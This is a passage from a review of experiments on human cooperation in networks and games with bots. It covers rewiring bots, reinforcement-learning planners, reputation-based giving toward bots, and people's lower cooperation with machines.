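In the other two covert conditions, the bots made no offers. They either always cooperated or played tit-for-tat, and neither strategy materially changed the decline seen without bots.

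Chance differences in starting rates make the most successful bots look more effective. Their groups started at 60.4% cooperation, compared with an average of 68.2% across the six conditions without disclosure, so some of the later rise could be a return to the average. Measured from that average, the rise is 11 points instead of 19. But these groups ended 43 points above the groups without bots, far more than a difference in starting rates could explain. In an analysis of individual choices, offers to drop defectors also did significantly better than each of the other five conditions.

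The finding that cooperation held steady with random offers is less convincing. In the 2013 experiment, cooperation declined when 30% of random pairs could change their tie, even though people had nearly twice as many chances to do so. The cooperative bots may have helped, since each person started with one as a neighbour, or these eight groups may have been lucky. The comparison with random offers still matters because it holds the number of offers constant, so extra chances to change ties can't by themselves explain why cooperation rose with one kind of offer and collapsed with another.

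In another condition, Shirado and Christakis told people which neighbours were bots and which offers came from bots. Offers to drop defectors still worked. Shirado and Christakis write in the paper's highlights that "network-engineering bots are effective even when identified as bots", but they tested disclosure only for this strategy and only with 16 bots.

### Why introductions backfired

Introducing people to cooperators destroyed cooperation because it discouraged the cooperators and hardly changed the defectors. Suppose a bot offers Ben, a defector, a tie to Ana, a cooperator. Gaining a cooperative neighbour should encourage Ben to cooperate, but having one more neighbour to pay for if he does discourages him. Shirado and Christakis estimate that these two influences nearly cancel out. Ana also has one more neighbour to pay for, but she gets nothing back from Ben, so she becomes less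 likely to cooperate.

The 2013 formulas give a rough estimate of the effect on Ana. If two of her four neighbours cooperate, she has a 40% chance of defecting next. Adding Ben as a fifth neighbour lowers the share of her neighbours who cooperate to 40% and raises her chance of defecting to 52%. If she instead drops one of her two defecting neighbours, her chance of defecting falls to 23%.

The bots also offered defectors the chance to drop other defectors. If Ben, a defector, drops another defector, a larger share of his remaining neighbours cooperate, and cooperating costs him less. Shirado and Christakis say that some people who had been on course to exploit others changed their minds in these groups, which rarely happens in groups without bots.

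These bots at first reduced the number of ties, but people then formed new ones, and by the last round they had about as many as people in groups without bots. This was the only condition in which the offers helped cooperators cluster together and in which cooperators eventually earned more than defectors. While ties were scarce, each act of cooperation helped fewer people, so the cooperation rate overstates how much people helped each other in the early rounds.

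### Why tit-for-tat bots made no difference

Bots that always cooperated failed, which agrees with the model by Fu and colleagues. Tit-for-tat bots also failed, which seems to contradict the model, because it predicts that such bots will help once there are enough of them.

There were probably too few bots. Each person started with an average of 5.4 neighbours, and the benefit of cooperation was twice the cost. Under the model, bots would then need to make up about 39% of a person's neighbours, but one bot made up only about 18%. People also gained human neighbours during the game, which raised the share required and lowered the share that were bots. The result is therefore not evidence against the prediction, but it does show that one tit-for-tat bot per person is too few.

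The payoffs support the same conclusion. With 5.4 neighbours, a person pays 27 cents to cooperate. A tit-for-tat bot then gives them 10 cents in the next round that it would otherwise have withheld, which is far less than they paid unless their human neighbours also respond.

Tit-for-tat works much better when a player has only one partner. Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023), in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated pairs of programs that learned to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by trial and error. When one program had to play tit-for-tat, most runs ended in mutual cooperation, even if neither program could cut the connection. In a pair, a learner that cooperates gives up 1 point and gets 2 back in the next round.

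The type of game also matters. In *Facilitating cooperation in human-agent hybrid populations through autonomous agents*, Guo, Shen and colleagues (2023) found that a minority of bots could bring a simulated population to full cooperation in the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, although adding more bots could disrupt it. Both games are milder dilemmas than the donation game. In a stag hunt, for example, cooperating is the best choice if the other player cooperates.

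### One bot with a more flexible rule

Sixteen bots for 16 people is a lot, even if each has only one tie. In their last condition, Shirado and Christakis used a single covert bot with five ties, about as many as the average person. It always cooperated, and after each round it applied the following rule to its human neighbours:

1. If the neighbour has just defected, drop them and connect to a randomly chosen person who has just cooperated.
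2. If the neighbour has cooperated but has a defecting neighbour, offer them the chance to drop that defector. If there are several, pick one at random.
3. If the neighbour and all of the neighbour's neighbours have cooperated, offer them a tie to another cooperator.

Groups with this bot cooperated significantly more than groups without bots, and cooperators again formed clusters. The bot first looked for cooperators to connect to, then helped them drop defectors. In later rounds, more than half of its actions were introductions. Introductions had ruined cooperation when they were the bots' only strategy, but this bot introduced cooperators only to each other, and only when they had no defecting neighbours left. By that time it had moved to the edge of the network, and the people kept up cooperation largely among themselves.

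The experiment doesn't show which part of the rule mattered. Shirado and Christakis compared the single bot only with the eight groups that had no bots and no extra offers, not with a single bot that made random offers. This bot could find cooperators anywhere in the group and connect to them, although they describe their bots as using only local knowledge. People had to wait for the software to offer them a tie, so a person trying to imitate the bot would have been at a disadvantage.

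Adapting to individuals does not always help, either. *Bot interventions in networked human cooperation*, Shirado's summary of a later talk, reports that "personalized intervention strategies did not work" and sometimes made matters worse. It gives no figures and does not say how those strategies differed from the single bot's rule, which also treated people differently depending on what they and their neighbours had done.

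### A planner trained on simulated players

Shirado and Christakis wrote their bots' rules by hand, but McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, used a computer to find a strategy for their "social planner". Each round the planner, which was not a player and had no neighbours, received the whole network and everyone's last choice, then recommended ties to make or break. The players could accept or refuse.

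The planner was a neural network designed to process graphs, and it learned by reinforcement learning, which means trying out actions and repeating those that bring a higher reward. The reward combined the players' wealth with a measure of the quality of the recommendations. Such learning takes far more games than people could play, so McKee and colleagues first ran experiments without the planner and built simulated players from the data. After the first round, simulated player i cooperated with probability

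$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 x_s+\beta_2 x_n+\beta_3 x_r+\theta_i)}},$$

where $x_s$ is the number of neighbours, $x_n$ the number who cooperate, $x_r$ the share who cooperate, and $\theta_i$ the player's own inclination to cooperate. The chance of accepting a recommendation depended on whether it was to make or break a tie and on whether the other player had just cooperated. McKee and colleagues trained 30 copies of the planner for up to 50 million simulated rounds each. The copies learned similar strategies, and the researchers chose one to use with people.

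The people played in groups of 16 for 15 rounds, with the same costs and benefits as in Shirado and Christakis's experiment. On average, 69.5% cooperated in the first round. McKee and colleagues compared the planner with a fixed network and two simpler planners. One picked 30% of all pairs at random and recommended cutting the tie if the pair had one and forming one if they didn't. The other, based on Shirado and Christakis's work, recommended separating cooperators from defectors, then linking cooperators to each other, along with a few random changes.

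| Condition | Groups | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 57.0% |
| Clustering of cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 13 | 77.7% |

Cooperation rose over time only with the trained planner, which did significantly better than each alternative. The number of recommendations does not seem to explain this, since the published counts imply that the planner made about 35 per group in each round, almost the same as the 36 in the random condition. One weakness is that the planner's training depended on data from the other conditions, so the researchers could not have run all four conditions side by side from the start.

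The planner treated ties between two cooperators and ties between two defectors in opposite ways, and was divided about mixed pairs:

| Pair | Recommended a tie if there was none | Recommended cutting an existing tie |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 99% | 3% |
| One cooperator, one defector | 58% | 50% |
| Two defectors | 0% | 100% |

Early in the game, it often recommended ties between defectors and cooperators, but later it increasingly recommended cutting them. The average defector received 1.4 recommendations per round to connect with a cooperator in the first four rounds, compared with 0.9 in the last four.

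The planner produced a network with a dense core made up almost entirely of cooperators and most of the defectors at the edge. Cooperators had about six more neighbours than defectors, on average. The defectors' few neighbours were nearly all cooperators.

To test whether this pattern explained the planner's success, McKee and colleagues wrote a simple "encouragement" planner that imitated it. Its advice came from a table of probabilities that depended only on what the two players had just done and the round number. It recommended cutting a tie between a cooperator and a defector 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% of the time in the last. In 14 new groups, it did as well as the original planner, which had learned the strategy through reinforcement learning.

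Both of these planners also produced many more ties than the alternatives, but the number of ties is unlikely to explain their results. Another planner created about as many ties as the trained planner but ignored what players had done, and cooperation fell. When a further planner created as many ties as it could, cooperation fell steeply.

### Why the planner's introductions succeeded

Like the bots that had failed in the earlier experiment, the planner introduced defectors to cooperators, but it also cut the defectors' ties to each other. Suppose Ben is a defector with one cooperating and four defecting neighbours. By the 2013 formula, he has a 16% chance of cooperating next. Introducing him to one more cooperator raises this to only 21%. If he also loses his four defecting neighbours, all his remaining neighbours cooperate, and his chance rises to 59%. He also has two neighbours to pay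 for instead of six.

The planner also protected the cooperators at the other end of the tie, by linking them to each other at almost every opportunity. If Ana has four neighbours and three cooperate, linking her to another defector raises her chance of defecting from 16% to 29%. If she has ten neighbours who all cooperate, a link to a defector raises it only from 5% to 8%. These figures come from a different experiment, and the formula leaves out the cost of having many neighbours, so they only illustrate why a new link to a defector can do much less harm among densely linked cooperators.

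Ties between defectors may also explain why clustering did worse here than in the earlier experiment. Shirado and Christakis's bots raised cooperation to 79.4% by offering everyone, including defectors, the chance to drop a defector. McKee and colleagues' clustering planner was meant to follow the same approach but didn't set out to break ties between defectors, and cooperation fell to 61.2%. Shirado and Christakis's groups also had a cooperative bot next to each person and twice as many rounds. Nobody has tested these differences separately, but both strategies that raised cooperation broke up ties between defectors.

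### Excluding defectors or keeping them in touch

Shirado and Christakis describe cutting ties to defectors as decentralised ostracism, because excluding someone this way requires no vote or central authority. It has advantages over the punishment that failed on the Chinese ring, because dropping a defector saves money instead of costing it, and people seldom drop cooperators.

Ostracism may work only when cooperation is already common. Ueshima and colleagues programmed one member of each simulated pair to connect to a cooperator and disconnect from a defector, but left it to learn whether to cooperate. Both programs soon defected, and neither learned that cooperating would be rewarded. When one program always cooperated and could change the tie in every round, it learned to shun defectors more often than cooperators, and cooperation recovered after a temporary fall. With half as many chances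 to change the tie, cooperation collapsed. A pair is a very small network, but the result may help explain why cutting ties works among people, since 60% to 70% of them cooperate from the first round.

People who lose their ties earn less. In the game with 5-cent costs, a defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 40 cents a round, and nothing if all four leave. In McKee and colleagues' experiment, grouping cooperators together gradually lowered defectors' earnings. People can also create this division without a machine. In the experiment reported in *Strong links promote the emergence of cooperative elites*, where participants could choose how strong to make their ties, cooperators prospered in a closely knit group while defectors earned little at the edge.

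Some of those excluded may not deserve it, because the bots judged people by their last choice. A conditional cooperator who had defected in response to defecting neighbours looked the same as someone who always defected. Shirado and colleagues found that some players kept defecting no matter how many ties they lost, and note that their results might have differed if people could have told these players from those who were only retaliating. Exclusion has the least effect on the behaviour of permanent defectors, though it protects others from them.

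Excluded players can also find it harder to return if cooperating takes resources they no longer have. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulates players who contribute to shared pools and can't cooperate once they are too poor. A planner decided how to divide each pool but didn't change the ties. Equal shares led to almost no cooperation, because defectors received as much as contributors. Shares in proportion to contributions kept cooperation at about 50% but produced great inequality, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65 (0 means that everyone has the same, and 1 that one player has everything). On a hub-dominated network, the trained planner achieved nearly full cooperation with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

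Oin and colleagues reduced the planner's strategy to a simpler rule that protected players with few neighbours from poverty, rewarded contributions among those with a moderate number, and kept hubs from accumulating too much. The players were simulated and copied one another based on payoffs, so the result gives a reason to test such a rule with people but does not predict how they would behave.

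With people, the strongest evidence for a conciliatory approach comes from McKee and colleagues' direct comparison, in which cooperation ended about 16 points higher under the trained planner than under clustering, and wealth was more equal. The planner was not purely conciliatory, since it gave defectors few neighbours and grew stricter towards the end. Even so, defectors never earned less than cooperators on average, so people can't have cooperated simply because it paid better at the time. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness and a wish to conform also played a part. But each person played only one game of 15 rounds and did not know how the planner would treat defectors. People who used such a system for months might notice that defecting pays.

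## Does reputation still work when some members are bots?

People choosing a new neighbour have usually had no dealings with that person, so they have to go by how the person has treated others. Reputation-based reciprocity can sustain cooperation in such cases, but only if people learn about exchanges they took no part in.

### Earning a good name and rewarding one

Suppose Ana helps Ben, and Carla later helps Ana because of it. If Ana helped because she expected Carla to find out, researchers call her act reputational giving. They call Carla's act rewarding reputations. Ana gains nothing from a good name if nobody rewards it, and Carla can't reward good names if nobody tries to earn one.

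In direct reciprocity, Ben knows what Ana did because she did it to him, but Carla, who wasn't involved, has to see it or hear about it. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) explains that a group therefore has to keep assessing everyone's reputation and sharing the results. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) points out that, other things being equal, people are less likely to know a new partner's reputation in a larger group or a sparser network. This complicates the earlier finding that fixed ties work best when people have few neighbours, because fewer ties also leave fewer routes for news about reputations.

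The group also needs a way to judge what it hears. Image scores depend only on a person's own acts. Under second-order norms, the judgement also depends on the reputation of the person they helped or refused to help, so refusing to help a known defector need not count against Ana.

### When people can see each other's record

Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2015), in *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups*, varied how much people knew about each other's past actions. They placed 243 students in 11 groups. The payoffs were the same as in the Spanish grid experiments, but the students could change their network. Everyone started with four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, the students made one choice that applied to all their neighbours, then could cut any ties and propose up to five new ones, which the other person could refuse. Depending on the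 condition, they saw the last one, three or five actions of everyone in the group, or none.

| Past actions shown | Cooperation over all rounds | Share of possible ties present at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 85% |
| 1 | 49% | 61% |
| 3 | 58% | 61% |
| 5 | 59% | 61% |

Without records of past actions, students knew how many of their neighbours had cooperated but not which ones, so they could not shun defectors. A tie to a defector did not lower a student's payoff, and students ended up tied to almost everyone while cooperation fell to about 20%. With records, they cut ties to defectors even though they gained nothing by it, and cooperation held steady. Showing just one past action produced most of the improvement. The further rise from one action to three is less certain because different students played those conditions a few months later.

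Students judged a possible neighbour by the share of cooperative actions on record, $\bar C$, and by the last action, $C_{\text{last}}$, which is 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. Cuesta and colleagues combine them into a single score,

$$r = w\,C_{\text{last}} + (1-w)\,\bar C ,$$

where w was about 0.28 when students saw three actions and 0.17 when they saw five. With five actions visible, someone who had cooperated three times but had just defected was about as welcome as someone who had cooperated only twice, including the last time. A longer record therefore made a single defection less damaging. Most students kept a good but imperfect record, such as two cooperative actions out of three.

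This experiment doesn't isolate reputation, in the sense of news about other people's dealings, because showing one past action also told students which of their own neighbours had defected, and they need to know that for direct reciprocity. Researchers disagree about what counts as reputation. An experiment by Melamed, Harrell and Simpson seemed to show that changeable ties could sustain cooperation without reputations. *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks* (2018) objects that reputation is absent only in a condition with no information at all, like the one Cuesta and colleagues ran.

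For *The effects of reputational and social knowledge on cooperation*, Gallo and Yan (2015) recruited 364 people through Mechanical Turk to form ties and then decide whether to pay to benefit all their neighbours. Some people saw only their own neighbours' past actions, while others saw everyone's. Gallo and Yan also varied whether people knew only their own ties or the whole network, making four conditions.

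Cooperation was almost twice as high when everyone's past actions were visible, according to the University of Cambridge. Since people in the other conditions already knew how their neighbours had behaved, the extra cooperation must have come from information about everyone else. Networks also became denser, and their best-connected members were highly cooperative.

Knowing who was tied to whom changed who benefited, but not the overall level of cooperation. When people could see both the ties and everyone's past actions, cooperators formed a separate community, dropped less cooperative members and refused their offers to reconnect. Each interaction inside that community was worth 23% more than one in the less cooperative community.

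Records also have to be reliable. Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2022) found in *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks* that uncertainty about reputations significantly lowered cooperation. When ties could change quickly, this uncertainty also made people more lenient in deciding whom to drop or accept, which kept cooperators from clustering.

But more information does not always increase cooperation. In *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation* (Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2016), 156 people played repeated two-person Prisoner's Dilemmas in groups of six. Cooperation was no higher when people learned the results of every game in their group than when they learned only the results of their own. People could judge a partner from their own repeated games together, which may have made the results of that partner's other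 games less important.

### Reputation alongside other reasons to give

A person in a real network may have several reasons to help the same neighbour. *The robustness of reciprocity* (Melamed, Simpson and Abernathy, 2020) tested whether one reason displaces another by combining direct reciprocity, paying it forward, reputational giving and rewarding reputations. Each form of reciprocity had three levels, including one where it was absent, giving 81 conditions. The 709 participants each made six decisions about how many of 10 points to give to someone, who would receive double the amount given.

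All four forms raised giving:

- People gave 0.51 points more when the recipient could repay them.
- They passed on 0.13 points more for each point that someone else had given them.
- They gave 0.41 points more when one other person would see the gift and could reward it, and 0.52 more when two would.
- They gave 0.18 points more for each point the recipient had given to others.

These effects mostly persisted when other forms of reciprocity were present. The exception was the reward for a good reputation, which disappeared when the recipient had already given something to the participant. Participants then responded to how the recipient had treated them and ignored how the recipient had treated others. This fits Corten and colleagues' result and suggests that reputation matters most between people who have not yet dealt with each other.

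The effects were small for a 10-point decision. The other players were simulated, and Melamed and colleagues drew those players' gifts at random so that the forms of reciprocity would not influence each other. The results therefore show how people respond to a single situation, but not whether giving would grow or shrink as people in a network reacted to one another.

### A chain of two people and two bots

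Bots complicate reputation because people may not want to reward a bot or may think that helping one deserves no credit. In *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions* (2025), Neto, Pires and colleagues note that people's moral judgements and the way machines learn can both affect how interactions are assessed. Harrell and Traeger report two experiments with adults in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* (2025).

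In the first, four players form a ring. Ana gives to Ben, Ben to Carla, Carla to Dan and Dan to Ana, so nobody can repay the person who gave to them. Each player has 10 tokens per round, and a token doubles in value when someone gives it away. Ana moves first. Dan sees how much she gave Ben before he decides how much to give her, then Carla sees how much Dan gave before she gives to him, and so on. Players never learn how much they received, so they can respond only to the recipient's reputation and to the prospect of building their own.

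Every ring contained two people and two bots in random positions. Harrell and Traeger told 1,140 participants which players were bots and told the other 1,052 that all four were people. The experiment therefore measures the effect of knowing about the bots. It does not compare mixed networks with all-human ones, although the paper describes its results that way.

The bots gave each recipient exactly as much as that recipient had just given someone else, and a bot that moved first gave all 10 tokens. Harrell and Traeger chose this rule because earlier research suggested that rewarding only generous people encourages giving, while always giving everything or always giving nothing can undermine it. If people gave less even with these bots, it would be hard to attribute the drop to the bots giving too little.

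Over 11 rounds, people who knew about the bots gave an average of 0.54 tokens less than people who didn't. In the statistical model, someone who believes that everyone is human and whose recipient has just given 5 tokens gives roughly 6.8, so the drop is about 8%. Nearly all of the drop was in gifts to bots. Based on the sum of the published estimates, disclosure lowered those gifts by about 0.7 tokens and made almost no difference to gifts to people. Knowing that a bot would decide how much to give them didn't affect people's generosity either.

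This result gives reason to doubt the earlier signs that labelling bots is harmless, which came from much smaller tests.

The drop could also spread, and bots that reward generosity exactly would pass on more of it than people do. People gave a recipient 0.38 tokens less for every token less that the recipient had given. If Ana gives a bot 0.7 tokens less than she would give a person, a person would respond by giving her about 0.27 tokens less, while one of these bots would give her the full 0.7 less.

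Even so, people in both conditions gave more to generous recipients, by about the same amount. Giving also rose slightly, by 0.02 tokens per round, whereas contributions had declined in many of the earlier games. But reputations were possible in every ring, so this experiment alone can't show that reputation kept giving high.

### Do bots deserve help?

In two rounds, Harrell and Traeger asked participants how much they cared about their reputation and whether the recipient deserved help. Concern for reputation was about the same whether or not people knew about the bots, and even when the player judging them was a known bot. But people were less likely to think a known bot deserved help, even when it had been as generous as a person.

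This belief seems to explain part of the drop in giving. People gave more to recipients they thought deserving. When Harrell and Traeger took the belief into account, the extra drop for known bots fell from 0.73 tokens to 0.38, leaving about half of it unexplained, and was no longer statistically significant. The questions covered only two rounds, so this analysis probably had less data to detect a difference. Since the experimenters did not vary the belief itself, some other attitude to machines could have lowered both the ratings and the gifts.

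Participants may have been less generous to bots because they thought the money would go to waste. Harrell and Traeger did not tell them what would happen to the bots' earnings. But the researchers point out that people in earlier research were also less generous to bots when another participant would receive the money, so waste can't be the whole explanation.

### Giving once, in private or in view

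In the chain experiment, each gift both rewarded the recipient's reputation and affected the giver's own, so the experiment could not separate these two parts of reputation-based reciprocity. In the second experiment, 1,985 different participants each made 16 separate decisions about whether to keep a token or give it away, which doubled it. They always knew which players were bots, and they had new partners each time.

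Participants decided four times in private whether to give. In another four decisions, they knew a third player would see their choice before deciding whether to give them a token. The odds of giving (the chance of giving divided by the chance of not giving) were about four times as high when the third player would see the choice. Someone with an even chance of giving in private would then give about 80% of the time. The private decisions always came first, so practice may account for some of the increase.

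So people still wanted to earn a good reputation when bots were present. It made no difference whether the observer was a bot or a person. Being observed multiplied the odds of giving by about three when the recipient was a person and by about five when it was a bot. But people's odds of giving to a bot were only about an eighth of their odds of giving to a person in private, and about a fifth when observed.

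The other eight decisions tested the second half. Participants learned whether a player had helped someone, then decided whether to give that player a token:

| Player being judged | Gave to them if they had helped | Gave to them if they had not helped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who could help a person | 68% | 16% | 52 points |
| Person who could help a bot | 63% | 22% | 41 points |
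| Bot that could help a person | 43% | 12% | 31 points |
| Bot that could help a bot | 43% | 11% | 32 points |

A good reputation still helped a bot considerably, but less than it helped a person. Bots that had helped received a token 43% of the time, compared with at least 63% for people who had helped. People also rewarded each other slightly less for helping a bot than for helping a person, and were more forgiving of those who had refused a bot.

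That second effect can determine whether people get back what they give up to build a good reputation. If Ana gives up a token to help a person, she raises her chance of receiving one from a human observer by 52 percentage points. A received token is worth two, so she gets back about 1.04 on average and roughly breaks even. If she helps a bot, her chance rises by only 41 points and she gets back 0.82, less than she gave up.

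Both experiments used fixed or assigned partners, so participants could not avoid bots. Harrell and Traeger suggest that people who could change partners might help only one another to protect their reputations, leaving bots to interact with other bots. Giving might then be common within each cluster, while the whole group did worse at any task that needed both people and bots. Neither experiment tested this. The bots in both were also simple programs, shown to participants as a picture of a robot with a letter for a name.

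### Knowing who did what

People also need to know whom a record belongs to. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a video game called Clean Up. Five players earn points by collecting apples in an orchard. The apples grow more slowly as a nearby river fills with pollution, and stop growing if it gets too dirty. Cleaning the river helps everyone, but players can't collect apples while cleaning.

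The experiment had 120 participants in 24 groups, who played seven two-minute games in each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour and could see a bar showing how much each of the others had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the others all looked alike and players saw only their own bar. Half the groups played the anonymous games first.

Groups cleaned and earned significantly more when players were identifiable. They did so by taking turns at the river rather than dividing it into territories, and groups that took turns more tended to earn more.

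Hughes and colleagues then trained 120 artificial players for each condition, using trial-and-error learning. Besides points for apples, each artificial player received an internal reward,

$$r_i = -\alpha\max(\bar c - c_{\text{self}},0) - \beta\max(c_{\text{self}}-\bar c,0),$$

where $c_{\text{self}}$ is the player's own recent cleaning and $\bar c$ the group average. On average α was about 2.7 and β about 0.18, so cleaning less than the average cost a player about 15 times as much as cleaning more by the same amount. The artificial players also cleaned and earned more when they were identifiable, and they too took turns.

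The collapse under anonymity follows fairly directly from how the model works. Its players' reward depends on how their cleaning compares with the group's, and in the anonymous condition Hughes and colleagues added heavy noise to that information. The turn-taking is stronger support for the model because players aren't directly rewarded for taking turns. Hughes and colleagues don't claim that reputation must drive people in this game. Players could also pay to deduct points from each other in both conditions, and it may be easier to punish the right person when everyone has a different colour.

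The people and the artificial players were never in the same groups, so the experiment did not directly test how people judge a bot. It suggests that a learning program can respond to reputation if its designers give it an incentive to maintain its standing and let it see who has contributed.

### What a bot's record refers to

In the chain experiment, people could learn little about a bot from its record, because all the bots followed the same rule. A bot that gave 2 tokens did so because its recipient had given 2 to somebody else. A person who saw only the small gift and responded by giving the bot little was punishing it for someone else's stinginess. A second-order norm, which also considers how the recipient had behaved, could avoid this mistake, but participants didn't have that information.

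A name could also stay the same while the player behind it changed. When a participant took more than 90 seconds to decide, a bot made the choice, and the participant could return in a later round. This happened to 79 people. Another 103 could not find a human partner within three minutes, so a bot filled that position too. The other players did not know about these substitutions, so in those rounds they credited or blamed a person for what a program had done. Harrell and Traeger left the substitutes' choices out of their analysis, and their results held when they also excluded everyone who had been idle. They did not study how people would judge a player if they knew that a program could take over that player's name.

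## Do people reciprocate with a partner they know is a machine?

In Harrell and Traeger's chain, people gave less to partners they knew were bots than to other people, even though the bots rewarded generosity exactly. This is an example of the machine penalty. Researchers have mostly studied it in pairs or small groups, where it is easier to see what each person is responding to. The penalty varies widely between experiments, and a few recent ones found none.

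### Machines that pass as people

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with Machines*, set out to build a program that could learn to cooperate with an unfamiliar partner in many kinds of repeated two-player game. They compared 25 existing algorithms, and only one, S++, did well against other programs on every measure. S++ cooperated with people infrequently, at about the same rate as people cooperated with each other.

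Crandall and colleagues suspected that S++ needed a way to communicate, so they added one and called the result S#. Before a game, S# computes a set of possible strategies from the payoffs. It rules out those that can't earn its target average payoff, then those that conflict with its partner's latest proposal. It follows one of the remaining strategies for a few rounds and adjusts the target according to what it earned. Each strategy has a simple logic, so S# can communicate its plan to its partner by choosing from 19 set messages.

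In the final experiment, 66 volunteers played three repeated games on a computer, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, without being told whether their partner was a person or S#. Letting players exchange messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Two copies of S# cooperated even more often, because people sometimes broke their promises or defected after cooperation had begun. Many participants couldn't tell S# from a person.

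In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) tested how telling people that their partner is a machine affects cooperation. According to Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, algorithms in repeated games could get people to cooperate as long as they thought they were playing a person, but cooperation collapsed once they knew they were playing an algorithm.

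### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and are willing to exploit it. Karpus and colleagues tested these explanations in nine experiments with nearly 2,000 people. Each person played a game once, knowing whether their partner was a human or an AI agent. In the main experiments, the AI chose each option about as often as people had in the same position.

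The clearest test was the Trust game. The first player can end the game with 30 points for each player or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with none. Second players who get to decide therefore know that their partner has trusted them. The other games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stag hunt and Chicken, which has the same structure as the snowdrift game.

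| Game | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person, so distrust can't explain why they cooperated less with it. In the Stag Hunt, where defecting against a cooperator lowers the defector's own earnings, the difference in cooperation was small and not significant. Participants therefore did not seem to be defecting just to do better than a machine. The evidence for lower cooperation with the AI is strongest in the Trust game. The 13-point gaps in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken were significant at the 5% level in one-sided tests but would be borderline in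 two-sided tests.

In another game, the second player could take a risk to do the first player a favour, but would gain nothing even if the first player returned the favour. 43% of first players returned it when their partner was a person, and 22% did when their partner was the AI. Those who took advantage of the AI also felt less guilty than those who took advantage of a person.

On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner in the Trust game or the Prisoner's Dilemma rated their guilt at 1.5 on average if the partner was a person and 0.7 if it was an AI. Most of them apparently felt little guilt in either case. The contrast seems smaller than in the paper's highlights, which state that people feel guilty about exploiting humans but not AI agents.

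Knowing that the other players are bots may matter less when there is no particular partner to exploit. Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani (2025), in *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, had 1,997 people each play against 20 bots in a game where the less popular of two options paid more. Half knew their opponents were bots, while the other half saw them described as players. The two groups had different beliefs about their opponents, but their choices differed by only about one percentage point.

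### A weaker penalty in Japan

The results of the American experiments might not apply to people in other countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues tested this in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) by repeating the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and comparing the results with those from the earlier American participants.

In Japan, 66% of second players in the Trust game cooperated with a person and 56% with the AI. This 10-point gap was not significant and was much smaller than the 41-point gap among Americans. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated at nearly the same rate with both, 41% and 42%. Those who exploited the AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 among Americans, and felt about as bad as those who exploited a person.

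Karpus, Shirai and colleagues say that people in Japan don't exploit cooperative machines, but their experiment can't establish this because it had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap of the size they observed between cooperation with humans and with machines. There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, but it comes mainly from the Trust game, since the difference between the countries in the Prisoner's Dilemma was not significant on its own.

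The explanation is also uncertain. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues cite research suggesting that people in Japan are more likely to believe that robots can have feelings, which might make exploiting one feel worse. But participants reported their guilt after they had chosen, so the guilt may not have caused their choices. The two groups also came from different online labour markets and took part at different times.

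### Who gets the machine's earnings?

In both countries, nobody received the points that the AI earned. When two people play the Trust game, the second player's cooperation gives the pair 140 points in total, and defection gives them 100. When the first player is an AI, cooperation gives people only 70 points, while defection still gives them 100. A second player who wanted to maximize people's total earnings would therefore cooperate with a person and defect against the AI.

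Defecting against such a machine is therefore not necessarily selfish. Someone might still feel obliged to return the favour, as many Japanese participants apparently did. But the experiment does not separate whether people care about machines from whether they will give up money when nobody else benefits.

In their replications of the American experiments, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues told half of 636 new participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented. People still exploited it in the Trust game. More people cooperated in Chicken than in the original experiments, but the replications took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the researchers found that people had become more averse to risk. They point out that earning money for an institution differs from earning it for a particular person.

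Karpus, Shirai and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when they knew that its payoff determined what another person earned. But who receives the money doesn't seem to fully explain why people cooperate less with machines. Harrell and Traeger (2025) point out in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* that earlier researchers also found this penalty when another participant received the bot's earnings.

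The problem is less serious in repeated games, because a person who expects the machine to reciprocate has a selfish reason to cooperate with it, even if nobody benefits from what it earns. But experiments that don't explain what happens to the machine's earnings probably overstate how much people object to cooperating with machines as such.

### The same behaviour under a different label

Machines often behave differently from people, so people may cooperate less with a machine because of what it does. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners assumed to be machines*, avoided this problem by using only human players. They placed 1,988 people in groups of four and told some of them that their three partners were machines.

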